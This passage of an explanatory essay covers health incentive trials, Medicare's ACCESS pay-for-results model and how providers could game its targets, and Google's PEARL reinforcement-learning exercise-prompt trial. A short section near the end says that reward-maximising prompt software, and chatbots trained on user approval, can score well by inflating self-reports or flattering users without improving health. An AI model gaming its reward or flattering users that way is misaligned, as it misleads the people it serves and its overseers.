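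Even if a surrogate such as step count predicts health reliably, paying people to raise it can make it less reliable. Suppose that, without payment, people whose phones record 8,000 steps a day have an average systolic pressure of 125, and people whose phones record 6,000 average 128. An insurer then offers money for 8,000 steps, and some of the second group reach it by carrying their phones on trips to the kitchen and bathroom that previously went unrecorded. Their pressure stays at 128. Among people who record 8,000 steps, those with the offer now have higher average blood pressure than those without it. An insurer who relied on the original link between steps and pressure would wrongly credit the scheme with a 3-point improvement.

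Prentice's condition is difficult to check. Checking it requires a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, with enough deaths or illnesses to compare. Even then, a comparison of paid and unpaid people with the same step count is not randomised, because the people who reach 8,000 steps when paid may differ from those who reach 8,000 unpaid. A surrogate may also work for one treatment but not another.

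*Limitations of Daily Step Count for Assessing Health in Older Adults* discusses a further limitation of step counts. A slow walk round a supermarket can add as many steps as a brisk uphill walk, but the uphill walk makes the heart work harder.

### What a few hundred steps are worth

The best recent evidence on steps and health is *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (Ding, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review in The Lancet Public Health. It pooled studies that recorded people's steps and then followed their health. Compared with people who walked 2,000 steps a day, those who walked 7,000 had a 47% lower risk of death during the follow-up, a 25% lower risk of cardiovascular disease and a 14% lower risk of type 2 diabetes.

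If every extra step cut the risk of death by the same proportion, 500 more steps would multiply the risk by 0.53^(500/5,000), or about 0.94, which is a 6% reduction. An extra 250 steps would lower it by 3%. Other estimates are similar. *Effects of Mobile Health Care App "Asmile" on Physical Activity* cites a meta-analysis that found a 15% reduction for 1,000 extra steps, and *Every 1,000 steps matter* cites a review with a range of 6% to 36%. That review found no consistent reduction in diabetes.

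These gains would be worthwhile if payment could produce them. The 868 extra steps in BE ACTIVE would correspond to about a 10% lower risk. In Wolverhampton, the more favourable estimate was 256 extra steps, among people who already averaged over 7,000. Ding and colleagues found that the risk curve flattens somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 steps, so the Wolverhampton increase would lower risk by less than 3%.

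The curves probably overstate the benefit of extra walking. A man with lung disease may walk only 2,000 steps a day because he is ill, and his illness also makes him more likely to die soon. Paying him to walk more won't cure it. Adjusting for recorded differences between people may not remove all of this bias, as the Illinois records showed. *Association of daily step counts and step intensity with mortality* followed Americans with a fatty liver disease. Those walking 8,000 to 11,999 steps a day appeared to have a 78% lower risk of death than those walking under 4,000 after adjustment for age and sex alone, and a 65% lower risk after further adjustment.

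A step count in one of these studies also reflects years of habit, whereas an incentive scheme may add a few months of walking. But most studies count steps for only a week or so, and an unusual week puts some people in the wrong group, which makes the link look weaker than it is.

Some observational evidence is described as if it came from an experiment. The paper on the Asmile app says that 2,000 extra steps reduced diabetes "in a randomized controlled trial of 9306 individuals". That trial randomised two drugs, and its participants chose how much to walk, so the comparison between walkers and non-walkers is observational. Trials that do randomise exercise seldom last long enough to count deaths. One that did, reported in *Effect of exercise training for five years on all cause mortality in older adults* (Stensvold, Viken and colleagues, 2020), assigned 1,567 Norwegians in their seventies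 to supervised exercise or to ordinary advice. About 4.5% of the exercisers died within five years, compared with 4.7% of the others. The comparison group was also fit and active, and there were few deaths, so this result doesn't refute the curves, but it does make them hard to take at face value.

### Paying people to stop smoking

Incentives have a much better record with smoking. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (Volpp, Troxel and colleagues, 2009) studied 878 smokers at a large American company. All received information about local programmes for quitting. Half could also earn $100 for completing one, $250 for quitting within six months, and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months. To collect the money for quitting, they had to pass a test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

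Around the time of the last payment, 14.7% of the people offered money had quit smoking, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later, many had gone back to smoking, and the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. That difference of 5.8 percentage points is equivalent to one additional person quitting for every 17 offered money.

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared a reward of about $800 for quitting with a scheme in which smokers deposited $150 of their own money and got it back, plus $650, if they quit. After six months, 15.7% of those offered the reward had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit scheme and 6.0% of those offered only the usual help. The deposit scheme did worse mainly because only 14% of people agreed to join it, compared with 90% for the reward. Using a calculation that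 divides an effect by take-up, Halpern and colleagues estimated that among people willing to accept either scheme, the deposit raised quitting by 13 percentage points more than the reward did. An employer who judged the deposit scheme only by the people who joined it would therefore choose the scheme that produces fewer quitters overall.

The people in these trials had agreed to join a study of smoking. *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, Harhay and colleagues, 2018) instead enrolled 6,006 smokers at 54 companies unless they opted out. Only 2.0% of those offered rewards and 2.9% of those given a $600 deposit account funded by the researchers stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 0.1% of those who received the usual information and messages. The money made a large relative difference, but about 97% of the people offered it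 went on smoking.

The latest Cochrane review, *Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025), pooled dozens of trials and found that incentives raised the share of people who had quit after six months or more by about half, from roughly 7 in 100 to 10 in 100. Most trials confirmed quitting with a breath, saliva or urine test. The effect remained in trials that checked again after the payments had ended. Among pregnant women, incentives roughly doubled the quit rate.

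A negative cotinine test is only a surrogate for better health, but one randomised trial of help with quitting also measured deaths. Anthonisen, Skeans and colleagues (2005), in *The Effects of a Smoking Cessation Intervention on 14.5-Year Mortality*, followed 5,887 smokers with early lung disease, some of whom had received an intensive programme of counselling and nicotine gum, without payments. After five years, 21.7% of that group had stopped smoking for good, compared with 5.4% of the others, and over 14.5 years its death rate was 15% lower. The confidence interval for that reduction is wide, from about 2% to 27%, but no trial of step counts has comparable evidence on deaths.

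Results for newborn babies are less consistent. In a British trial of vouchers worth up to £400, Tappin, Sinclair and colleagues (2022) found that 27% of pregnant women offered the vouchers had quit smoking by late pregnancy, compared with 12% of those offered only the usual service. The babies' average birth weight hardly differed between the groups. Only 15 more women in every 100 quit with the vouchers, so the average would change by only about a seventh of any benefit to their babies. A French trial by Berlin, Goldzahl and colleagues (2021) found fewer serious problems among newborns in the group offered incentives (4, compared with 18), but these numbers are small.

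### Weight and medicine

A $550 discount on insurance premiums failed to produce weight loss, but the Game of Stones trial offered a similar sum with better results. The trial, reported in *Text Messages With Financial Incentives for Men With Obesity* (Hoddinott, O'Dolan and colleagues, 2024), recruited 585 men in Belfast, Bristol and Glasgow. One group received daily text messages and £400 in a notional account, and lost part of the money for each weight target they missed. The targets were to be 5% below their starting weight after three months, and 10% below it after six months and after a year. A second group received only the texts, and a third went on a waiting list.

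After a year, the men with money at stake had lost an average of 4.8% of their weight, compared with 2.7% for those who only got texts and 1.3% for those on the waiting list. The adjusted difference between the money group and the waiting list was 3.2 percentage points (confidence interval 1.9 to 4.6), or about 3.5 kilograms for a man weighing 110 kilograms. The trial planned to compare each group only with the waiting list, so the 2-point gap between the money and text-only groups is weaker evidence of what the money added. About a quarter of the men didn't come back to be weighed. The final weigh-in came as the money ended, so these results don't show whether the men kept the weight off afterwards, which is the hardest part.

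Weight loss is a reasonable surrogate for a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but a doubtful one for a lower risk of heart attack and stroke. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial of intensive coaching on diet and exercise, people at high risk who lost several kilograms developed type 2 diabetes 58% less often over about three years than people given a placebo. In Look AHEAD, a trial among people who already had diabetes, participants also lost substantial weight, but after nearly ten years the trial had detected no reduction in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths.

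The HeartStrong trial enrolled people at much higher risk, 1,509 patients who had just had a heart attack (Volpp, Troxel and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction*). Two-thirds received electronic pill bottles, a daily lottery they could win only if they had taken their medicine, and the option of having a friend or relative told when they missed it. The rest received usual care. Over the next year, the two groups returned to hospital with vascular problems or died at nearly the same rate. The ratio between the groups' rates was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.52.

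These drugs work, so the likely problem is that the programme did little to increase how often patients took them. Pharmacy records suggested that patients in the programme had medicine to take on 46% of days, compared with 42% for the others. If taking the drugs every day cut these events by 30%, taking them on an extra 4 days in every 100 would cut them by about 1%, far too little for a trial of 1,509 people to detect.

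### Why some payments worked

The successful schemes checked a result that was hard to fake, but so did several unsuccessful ones, including the premium discount, which depended on weight measured on a scale, and TRIPPA, which measured activity with an independent device. Verification prevents a scheme from looking successful when it isn't, but it doesn't make the scheme work on its own.

Ladapo, Orstad and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Goal-Directed and Outcome-Based Financial Incentives for Weight Loss*, tested whether paying for a verified result works better than paying for the steps towards it. They gave a weight-loss programme to 668 patients with obesity in poor neighbourhoods of New York and Los Angeles. Some could also earn money for losing weight, and others for steps such as attending sessions and recording what they ate. After six months, the share who had lost at least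 5% of their weight was 49% among those offered money for results, 39% among those offered money for behaviour, and 22% among those offered none. Both kinds of payment worked better than no payment, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

How much a behaviour improves health seems to matter more. The average reduction in risk among people offered a scheme is roughly the extra share who change their behaviour, multiplied by how much each one's risk falls. The table applies this to three trials, using round figures for the fall in risk. It assumes that stopping smoking halves the risk of death, that the pills cut heart problems by 30%, and, generously, that the link between steps and survival is entirely causal.

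| Trial | Extra behaviour | Gain from the behaviour | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers offered $750 | 5.8 more quitters per 100 | 50% | 2.9% |
| BJ's | 8.3 more exercisers per 100, at 1,070 steps a day | 13% | 1.1% |
| HeartStrong | 4 more days with medicine per 100 | 30% | 1.2% |

The BJ's programme changed the reported habits of a larger share of people than the smoking trial did, but its likely benefit is well under half as large. These gains would last only as long as the behaviour did. People would have to keep walking every day, while someone who has quit smoking for a year has some chance of never starting again.

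The same percentage reduction in heart attacks prevents more of them among people who start at higher risk. Among 10,000 heart patients who would otherwise have 1,000 further attacks, a 1% reduction prevents ten. Among young shop workers, if 20 in every 10,000 would have had an attack, it prevents one for every 50,000 workers. This difference is the best argument for the "more targeted approaches" that an editorial on the BJ's trial suggested, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). But targeting high-risk patients does little good if the payment barely changes what they do, as happened in HeartStrong.

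### Too short, too weak or too small?

Defenders of wellness programmes have said that trials like those at BJ's and Illinois did not test the programmes fairly. When the first BJ's results appeared, MinnPost suggested that neither trial may have lasted long enough, and that larger payments might be necessary. In a passage quoted by HR Dive, Song and Baicker themselves acknowledged that behaviour might change before health improves, or might be easier to change than health.

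The three-year results support the second interpretation. If better habits were slowly improving health, some sign of it should have appeared in the second 18 months, and none did. Blood pressure responds to exercise and weight loss within months, and the Diabetes Prevention Program found a large effect on diabetes within about three years. Heart attacks and cancers take longer to develop, so the trials can't rule out a benefit there, but it would have to occur without an earlier improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or weight.

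Whether the trials were too small depends on the outcome. At Illinois, Reif and colleagues gave confidence intervals for each measure after two years.

| Outcome | Control average | Largest reduction within the interval | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 122.4 mm Hg | 1.5 | 1% |
| LDL cholesterol | 101.2 mg/dL | 2.7 | 3% |
| Weight | 84.8 kg | 3.0 | 4% |
| Days with an emergency visit | 0.28 | 0.10 | 36% |
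| Days in hospital | 0.23 | 0.19 | 83% |

The trial was large enough to rule out an average reduction in blood pressure of more than 1.5 points. Pooled drug trials suggest that a 5-point reduction prevents about 10% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, so a 1.5-point reduction would prevent about 3%. Dividing by take-up raises the limit to about 2.6 points for people who took part, which is still modest.

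The objection has some force for weight. The interval includes a loss of 3 kilograms, so the Illinois trial doesn't rule out an effect about as large, in proportion, as the one considered a success in Game of Stones. The estimate is imprecise because people's weights vary widely and the control group had no starting measurements. The trial was plainly too small to assess effects on hospital care. It could have missed a one-third reduction in emergency visits, though the other results give no reason to expect one.

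The remaining objection, that the programmes were too weak, is probably right. The average employee at BJ's completed 1.3 of the eight modules. *Best Practices that Drive Health and Well-Being Success* (2022), from the industry body HERO, compares the BJ's programme with HERO's own recommendations, which include a written strategic plan, support from senior leaders and employees who champion the programme. But Song and Baicker designed the programme to resemble what American employers offer. If it was too weak to improve anyone's health, many of the programmes that employers now pay for are probably too weak as well. Showing that a better programme works would require a trial of that programme.

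SHRM, an association for human resources staff, cited the British study DiRECT as evidence that more focused help can work. People with early type 2 diabetes replaced all their normal food with a special diet, with support from a nurse or dietitian, and 53 of them were in remission two years later. The result is impressive, but the participants weren't paid, and a medically supervised diet is very different from a nutrition class that gives people a gift card for finishing.

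*The Impact of Financial Incentives on Health and Healthcare* (Einav, Lee and Levin, 2017) offers some support for larger payments. It studied a large American employer that tied substantial rewards directly to employees' health. About 80% of eligible staff took part, far more than at BJ's, and their health improved over four years. But the employer did not randomise the rewards, and regression to the mean could account for some of the gains among workers with the worst initial readings.

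## Paying the provider by results

The employer that Einav, Lee and Levin studied paid its workers for better health readings. An insurer can instead use outcome-based payment, a contract that pays a provider according to measured results in the people it serves and lets the provider choose how to achieve those results. In July 2026 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, began a ten-year test of such contracts with organisations that use technology to manage long-term illness.

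The scheme is ACCESS. Its basic rules are in the *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

### How ACCESS pays

Joining is voluntary for organisations and patients. Any organisation enrolled to bill Medicare for doctors' services can apply, except laboratories and equipment suppliers, but it must appoint a doctor to oversee care. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reported that CMS had accepted 160 organisations for the launch, including online clinics, makers of wearable devices and app developers.

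Patients enrol in one or more of four tracks, each covering a group of conditions. The fees and targets below come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | Fee for first year | Fee for later years | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15 points; body mass index below 30 or weight down by 5% |
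| Heart, kidney and metabolic | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or diseased arteries | $420 | $210 | As above, plus blood sugar for people with diabetes |
| Muscle and joint pain | Pain lasting over three months | $180 | None | Better score on a questionnaire, such as 8 points out of 100 for back pain |
| Depression and anxiety | Either condition | $180 | $90 | Depression score down by 5 points, anxiety score down by 4 |

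Medicare pays 80% of each fee and the patient pays the rest, unless the provider waives that share. A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them. For someone with high blood pressure and none of the other conditions, success usually depends on blood pressure, because the provider's only other tasks are to submit one set of blood tests and keep the patient's weight within bounds.

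Blood pressure readings must come directly from a connected cuff, with no manual entry, but patients can report their own weight from a home scale. In the pain and depression tracks, the results are patients' answers to questionnaires. This kind of measure improved at BJ's while clinical readings did not, but it is hard to see what else CMS could use for back pain, which a blood test can't measure.

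CMS pays the fee in monthly instalments until it has paid half, then holds back the rest until the year is over. To earn all of it, a provider needs half of its patients to succeed. Below that level the rule is:

share of fee earned = success rate ÷ 50%, but never less than half

If 40% of patients succeed, the provider earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the fee. If 20% succeed, 20 ÷ 50 is 40%, but the provider keeps 50% of the fee.

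The success rate therefore affects the fee only between 25% and 50%. Within that range, one more success in the first track is worth $576 to the provider, twice Medicare's $288 share of the fee, because it raises the payment for every patient. A provider at 5% gains nothing directly by reaching 20%, although CMS can expel providers whose results are very poor. CMS plans to raise the 50% threshold with each year of participation, but has fixed it for everyone until the end of 2027.

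A second adjustment discourages a provider from collecting the fee while someone else treats the patient. At least 90% of the provider's patients must go without certain substitute services from other Medicare providers, such as a new physiotherapy assessment for the same bad back. If only 80% do, the provider earns 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the fee. This cut can't exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two cuts.

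ACCESS doesn't require providers to use AI, but its fees encourage them to. The first track pays $30 a month, which buys very little of a clinician's time. The Request for Applications gives the example of exercise therapy guided by AI, with wearable monitoring and a physiotherapist in charge. It also allows software to deliver treatment directly under a clinician's supervision. Some of that software may not yet have the authorisation that medical devices normally need. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot in which the Food and Drug Administration can let ACCESS patients use such software while its makers collect data on safety and performance.

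### Blood pressure that falls by itself

Most of these targets measure change since the patient enrolled, and some patients would have improved anyway. Suppose Ruth joins the first track with a systolic pressure of 150. Blood pressure varies with sleep, stress and the time of day, so her usual pressure may be higher or lower than that. Among people with a reading of 150, more usually have a lower pressure than a higher one, because pressures well above 150 are rarer than pressures below it. If all these people come back for a second reading, their average will be below 150.

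This is the same regression to the mean that may explain part of the gains among Vitality's least active members. Its expected size is:

expected second reading = mean + reliability × (first reading − mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's readings that reflects lasting differences between them. It is 1 if a person's reading never changes and 0 if readings are pure chance. With a mean of 130 and a reliability of 0.7, people like Ruth, whose first reading was 20 points above the mean, have an expected second reading of 130 + 0.7 × 20, or 144. Their average falls by 6 points without any treatment, so a company that had given them a useless app could truthfully report a 6-point improvement.

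Averaging several readings reduces the problem because chance variations partly cancel out. If three readings vary independently, the reliability of their average is (3 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 0.875. The table assumes that single readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Ruth's baseline of 150 is | Expected second measurement | Fall without treatment | Chance of a 15-point fall without treatment |
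|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 144 | 6 points | 20% |
| The average of three readings | 147.5 | 2.5 points | 3% |

ACCESS requires an average of at least three readings, which protects Medicare from paying for a good deal of luck. This works less well if the readings are close together, and the requirement itself doesn't specify different days. If Ruth takes all three in the ten minutes after an argument with her sister, they will all be high.

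Depression scores have less protection. Someone who joins for depression alone must score at least 10 on a standard questionnaire, and the 5-point improvement is measured from that same score. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would recover somewhat by themselves. Averaging can't remove this improvement, because it is real even though the provider didn't cause it.

A comparison group deals with both problems. If patients in a programme improve by 14 points and similar patients outside it improve by 6, the programme's effect is about 8 points. ACCESS will use a comparison group to evaluate the whole scheme, but each provider's fee depends only on how much its own patients improve, which is the 14 points in this example.

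### The Camden trial

The difference can be very large, as a trial in Camden, New Jersey, showed. A local coalition of health providers sought out the patients who used hospitals most, an approach known as hotspotting. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home after they left hospital, went with them to appointments and helped them sort out medicines and benefits. In *The Hot Spotters* (2011), the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande reported that the first 36 patients had gone from 62 hospital and emergency visits a month to 37, though there was no control group to compare them with. He remarked in passing that some of them might have improved on their own, but still called the net savings "almost certainly, revolutionary".

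The economist Amy Finkelstein and colleagues tested the programme in *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020). During a hospital stay, they enrolled 800 patients who had complex medical and social problems and had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months. They randomly assigned half to the programme and half to usual care.

| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital during the six months before | 100% | 100% |
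| Back in hospital within 180 days | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Apparent improvement | 38 points | 38 points |

The first row is 100% because the entry rules required it. People enter a study like this during a crisis, and many crises pass. After adjustment, readmission was 0.8 percentage points higher with the programme, with an interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 higher. A small benefit is still possible, but the programme didn't cause the 38-point fall. A contract that paid for improvement since enrolment would have paid the coalition well for that fall.

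### Other ways to meet the targets

A provider can also raise its success rate by choosing patients who are already close to the target. Ruth's neighbour has an average pressure of 132, so she needs to lose only a little over 2 points to meet the target of below 130. On the same assumptions as before, with three readings averaged each time, she has a 39% chance of meeting it without treatment, compared with Ruth's 3%. The provider earns the same $360 whichever of them meets the target.

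CMS has tried to limit this. A provider must treat every qualifying condition in a track, and needs approval to exclude any type of patient not on CMS's list of exclusions. Patients who already meet all their targets usually earn the provider only half the fee. Providers can also succeed by lowering a reading by 15 points, which gives them a reason to accept people with very high readings, since getting Ruth to 135 is easier than getting her below 130. But providers may advertise directly to patients, so a company can recruit people like the neighbour without turning Ruth away. The Request for Applications mentions using software to sort patients by risk as a way to improve care, but a provider could use similar software to predict who will meet the targets.

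CMS will also publish each provider's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are. That should help patients choose, but it can make providers more likely to avoid risky patients where the adjustment misses something a doctor can see. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing adjusted death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with those elsewhere. They found that surgeons shifted towards operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off.

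Providers can also benefit from choosing when to measure. They have 60 days after enrolment to submit a baseline. In the two heart, kidney and metabolic tracks, they can submit the final result at any point from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it. A company that sees Ruth's readings every morning could wait for a bad week at the start and a good week at the end. If it could choose the best of five final averages, her chance of success without treatment would rise from 3% to about 10%. The original rules required a final measurement at the end of the year to show that the improvement had lasted. Under the current rules, CMS still collects later readings from a patient who succeeds early, but a relapse doesn't cancel the success.

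*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied American job-training agencies whose awards depended on whether trainees had work on the day they left. The agencies tended to record the exit of employed trainees promptly and delay recording the exit of those without work. This gaming made the training less effective.

Dropping patients who do badly is harder in ACCESS. A provider can remove someone only for a few reasons, such as a move out of its area or a lasting loss of contact. Patients who quit or stop responding still count as failures in the success rate. Many of the trials of step payments would have looked worse under this rule. However, if a provider doesn't submit a baseline within 60 days, the patient leaves the scheme, and it isn't clear from CMS's payment rules whether such patients count. If they don't,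 a provider could look at the first readings and let the deadline pass for the patients it didn't want.

Finally, a provider can add medication. This is often what a patient needs, since drugs that lower blood pressure prevent heart attacks and strokes. But the provider doesn't pay for the drugs. An unaffiliated pharmacy bills Medicare for them separately, and they don't count as substitute services. If a weight-loss drug costing thousands of dollars a year gets a patient to the 5% target, the provider keeps its $360 and Medicare also pays for the drug.

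Extra tablets can also harm the patient. If an 80-year-old's blood pressure falls from 144 to 128, that counts as a success under the rules, even if she feels dizzy when she stands up. CMS says it will monitor claims and clinical data for overtreatment and can remove providers who persist in it. Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome and doesn't show whether a patient has fallen or fainted, so someone has to check for that separately.

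### Why pay for results at all?

Paying for activity has an obvious weakness. "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity," Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said at an event for ACCESS in September, according to Payerchin.

Software makes this weakness more expensive. A nurse who earns a fee for every call can make perhaps 30 calls a day, which limits the bill, but a program can send 30,000 messages at almost no extra cost. CMS uses this argument against adding digital services to its ordinary price list. A fixed fee removes the reason to send pointless messages, and linking it to results gives the provider some reason to send useful ones. This arrangement also lets a provider try a new method without waiting for Medicare to approve a billing code for it.

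Medicare still pays for activity. It had planned to stop paying for remote monitoring by outside companies, but it postponed the change until 2029 after protests from the virtual care industry, according to Vaidya's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (2026). ACCESS also pays a patient's usual doctor about $30 for reviewing a progress update, up to about $100 a year. The pharmacists' trade body, NCPA, tells its members in *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) that three "patient engagements" a year could earn $100 per patient.

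Paying for results also transfers risk to the provider, including the risk of bad luck. Suppose a small clinic has 50 patients, each with an even chance of success. In about one year in six, 21 or fewer will succeed, and the clinic will lose at least 16% of its fee even though it performed no worse than usual. A lucky year brings no bonus to offset this. A company with 50,000 patients hardly faces this problem. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues more generally that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems they need to manage it.

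I think there is a good case for paying by results when the measure is hard to fake and closely tied to health, as blood pressure from a connected cuff mostly is. The case is weaker for pain and depression. Either way, a provider's success rate can set its fee, but Medicare needs other evidence to judge whether patients gained.

### What the evaluation could show

CMS is running a randomised trial inside the Medicare scheme. When a patient tries to enrol in a track, CMS randomly assigns them either to a group that can join or to a control group that can't join that track for 12 months. In the first year, nine in ten can join. Controls keep all their normal Medicare care.

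This is a much better design than most of the insurers' studies used, because regression to the mean, natural recovery and the motivation to sign up should affect both groups equally. Medicare's claims records also cover hospital stays and spending for everyone, including people who never speak to an ACCESS provider.

The uneven split makes the trial less precise. With 10,000 patients, putting 9,000 in one group and 1,000 in the other gives a standard error two-thirds larger than an even split would. Effects on spending are especially hard to detect because a few patients have very large bills. Suppose annual spending has a standard deviation of $20,000, and ACCESS saves $288 per patient, just enough to cover Medicare's share of the fee in the first track. The trial would need about 420,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that saving with a nine-to-one split, compared with about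 150,000 with an even split. CMS may change the split or stop randomising in later years, depending on enrolment and on how well the evaluation can detect an effect.

A different difficulty is that providers report blood pressure readings only for patients who join, so the controls have no baseline in the system and no connected cuff. Unless the evaluators measure the controls separately, they may learn more about hospital bills than about the results Medicare is paying for. The controls can also enrol after a year, which is a short time to detect an effect on heart attacks and strokes.

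The trial also can't show whether any benefit came from paying by results. It compares people who can use ACCESS with people who can't, so the benefit might come from the software, the extra attention or the medication. To test the payment, CMS would have to give some providers the same fee with no conditions and compare their patients' health with that of patients whose providers are paid by results.

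No such results exist yet. The first final readings, for pain and depression, are due in January 2027 at the earliest. According to Payerchin, Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, described at the September event a woman in her seventies whose blood pressure check during a routine call alerted her nurses. They restarted her medication and followed up until her pressure was normal. The service may well have helped her, but one patient, chosen because of a high reading, isn't enough to tell how often it helps.

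*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that CMS will add tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and stopping smoking in spring 2027. Kennedy said private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. By law, ACCESS can become permanent only if Medicare's actuaries certify that it improves care without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming care. Private insurers don't have to wait for that certification, but an insurer that copies the fee without the control group will see only how its patients changed after they enrolled.

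## Software that learns which prompts change behaviour

A company that receives $30 a month for an ACCESS patient will probably rely on automated messages, so it has to decide what to send each patient, and when. Some apps make these decisions with reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error which prompts earn the highest reward. Google, which owns Fitbit, tested the method on users of the Fitbit app in a trial called PEARL. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and the results.

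### How the software chooses a prompt

PEARL's software had 12 options each day. It chose one of six themes, such as planning a walk or the benefits of exercise, and one of two times, 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. The app then drew a message on that theme at random from a library of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages, and a language model wrote some that the scientists checked. In simplified form, the procedure was:

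```
every night, for each user:
    context = age, weight, usual steps, recent steps,
              recent prompts, day of the week
    for each of the 12 options:
        estimate the reward, given the context
    usually:    pick the option with the highest estimate
    sometimes:  pick one of the 12 at random
    send the prompt at the chosen time
    24 hours later:
        reward = (steps since prompt - usual steps) / usual steps
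        save the context, option and reward

every week:
    update the estimates from everyone's saved records
```

If Joan usually walks 5,000 steps a day and walks 5,500 in the 24 hours after a prompt, the reward is 500 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1. If she walks 4,500, it is −0.1.

The random choices stop the software from settling on one kind of prompt too early. Joan's first prompt about planning might arrive on a wet Tuesday when she hardly leaves the house. Software that always repeated its best option so far might never send her another, even if planning would suit her well. But each random choice also replaces the prompt that currently looks best, so Joan may get a less effective one that day. Engineers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

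Choosing prompts at random also helps when a message arrives as Joan is already lacing her shoes. Her plans for the day can't have influenced which prompt she got, so differences in how many steps she takes afterwards reflect the prompts and luck. However, the software sent one prompt every day, so its records could show that one prompt worked better than another, but a control group was needed to show that any prompt worked better than no prompt.

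Each weekly update has to allow for the fact that an older version of the software chose the prompts in the records. It does this by giving each record a weight:

weight = chance of that option under the new version ÷ chance under the old version

If the old version sent planning prompts on 10% of days like this one, and the new version would send them on 30%, each recorded day with a planning prompt counts three times.

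The software can't learn much from Joan alone. If her daily step count has a standard deviation of 2,500, and one prompt adds 200 more steps a day than another, a test would need about 2,450 days of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PEARL lasted 60 days, so the software pooled the records of everyone using it, and Joan's prompts would depend largely on how people like her had responded. The three features that most influenced its estimates were walking patterns before the study, body weight and age.

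### What the reward leaves out

PEARL's software is a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm named after the slot machine. Each prompt is like a machine with an unknown payout that depends on the context. The software is designed to maximise only the reward from today's choice, so a prompt that gets Joan out this afternoon earns its full reward even if it irritates her into switching off notifications next week. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that software can't learn to keep people engaged if the reward doesn't reflect whether they stay.

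The reward also depends only on the step count, not on Joan's blood pressure. If she walks on an inflamed knee, or wears her tracker for more of the day, the reward rises just as it would if she took up a healthy habit.

Designers could choose a different reward. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, list the main design decisions as how often the software acts, what it records about the user, what it can do and what it is trained to maximise. In two of the studies they use, software was trained to help people prepare to quit smoking. The reward was the effort users said they had put in, from 0 to 10, so a message that made people rate themselves more generously could have scored as well as one that made them try harder. Training a chatbot on its users' approval carries a similar risk.

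### The PEARL trial

Between February and June 2024, Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users aged 22 to 60 who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Nobody was paid. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, three of which received a daily prompt from the same library. One group got random prompts, and another got prompts chosen by the learning software. The "fixed" group got more prompts about the barriers to exercise they had reported in a survey at the start. The control group got no prompts from the study.

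| Group | People analysed | Daily steps in month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 1,813 | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random prompts | 1,902 | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed prompts | 2,003 | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learning software | 1,993 | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

People who received prompts from Google's software walked 676 more steps a day in the first month, but people who received no prompts also walked 390 more. Without a control group, Google could have attributed the whole 676-step increase to its software. Spring was arriving, volunteers for a walking study may already have decided to walk more, and the trial selected people with low recent step counts, some of which would have risen anyway through regression to the mean.

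After statistical adjustment, the learning group gained 296 more steps a day than the control group in the first month and 210 more in the second. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 140 to 452 steps for the first month and 46 to 374 for the second. Random and fixed prompts had no detectable effect compared with no prompts.

The researchers had planned to judge the trial on four other comparisons, all for the second month. None of them compared the learning software with no prompts.

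| Planned comparison in month 2 | Difference in daily steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts against none | +63 | −102 to 228 |
| Fixed against random | +12 | −148 to 172 |
| Learning against random | +147 | −15 to 309 |
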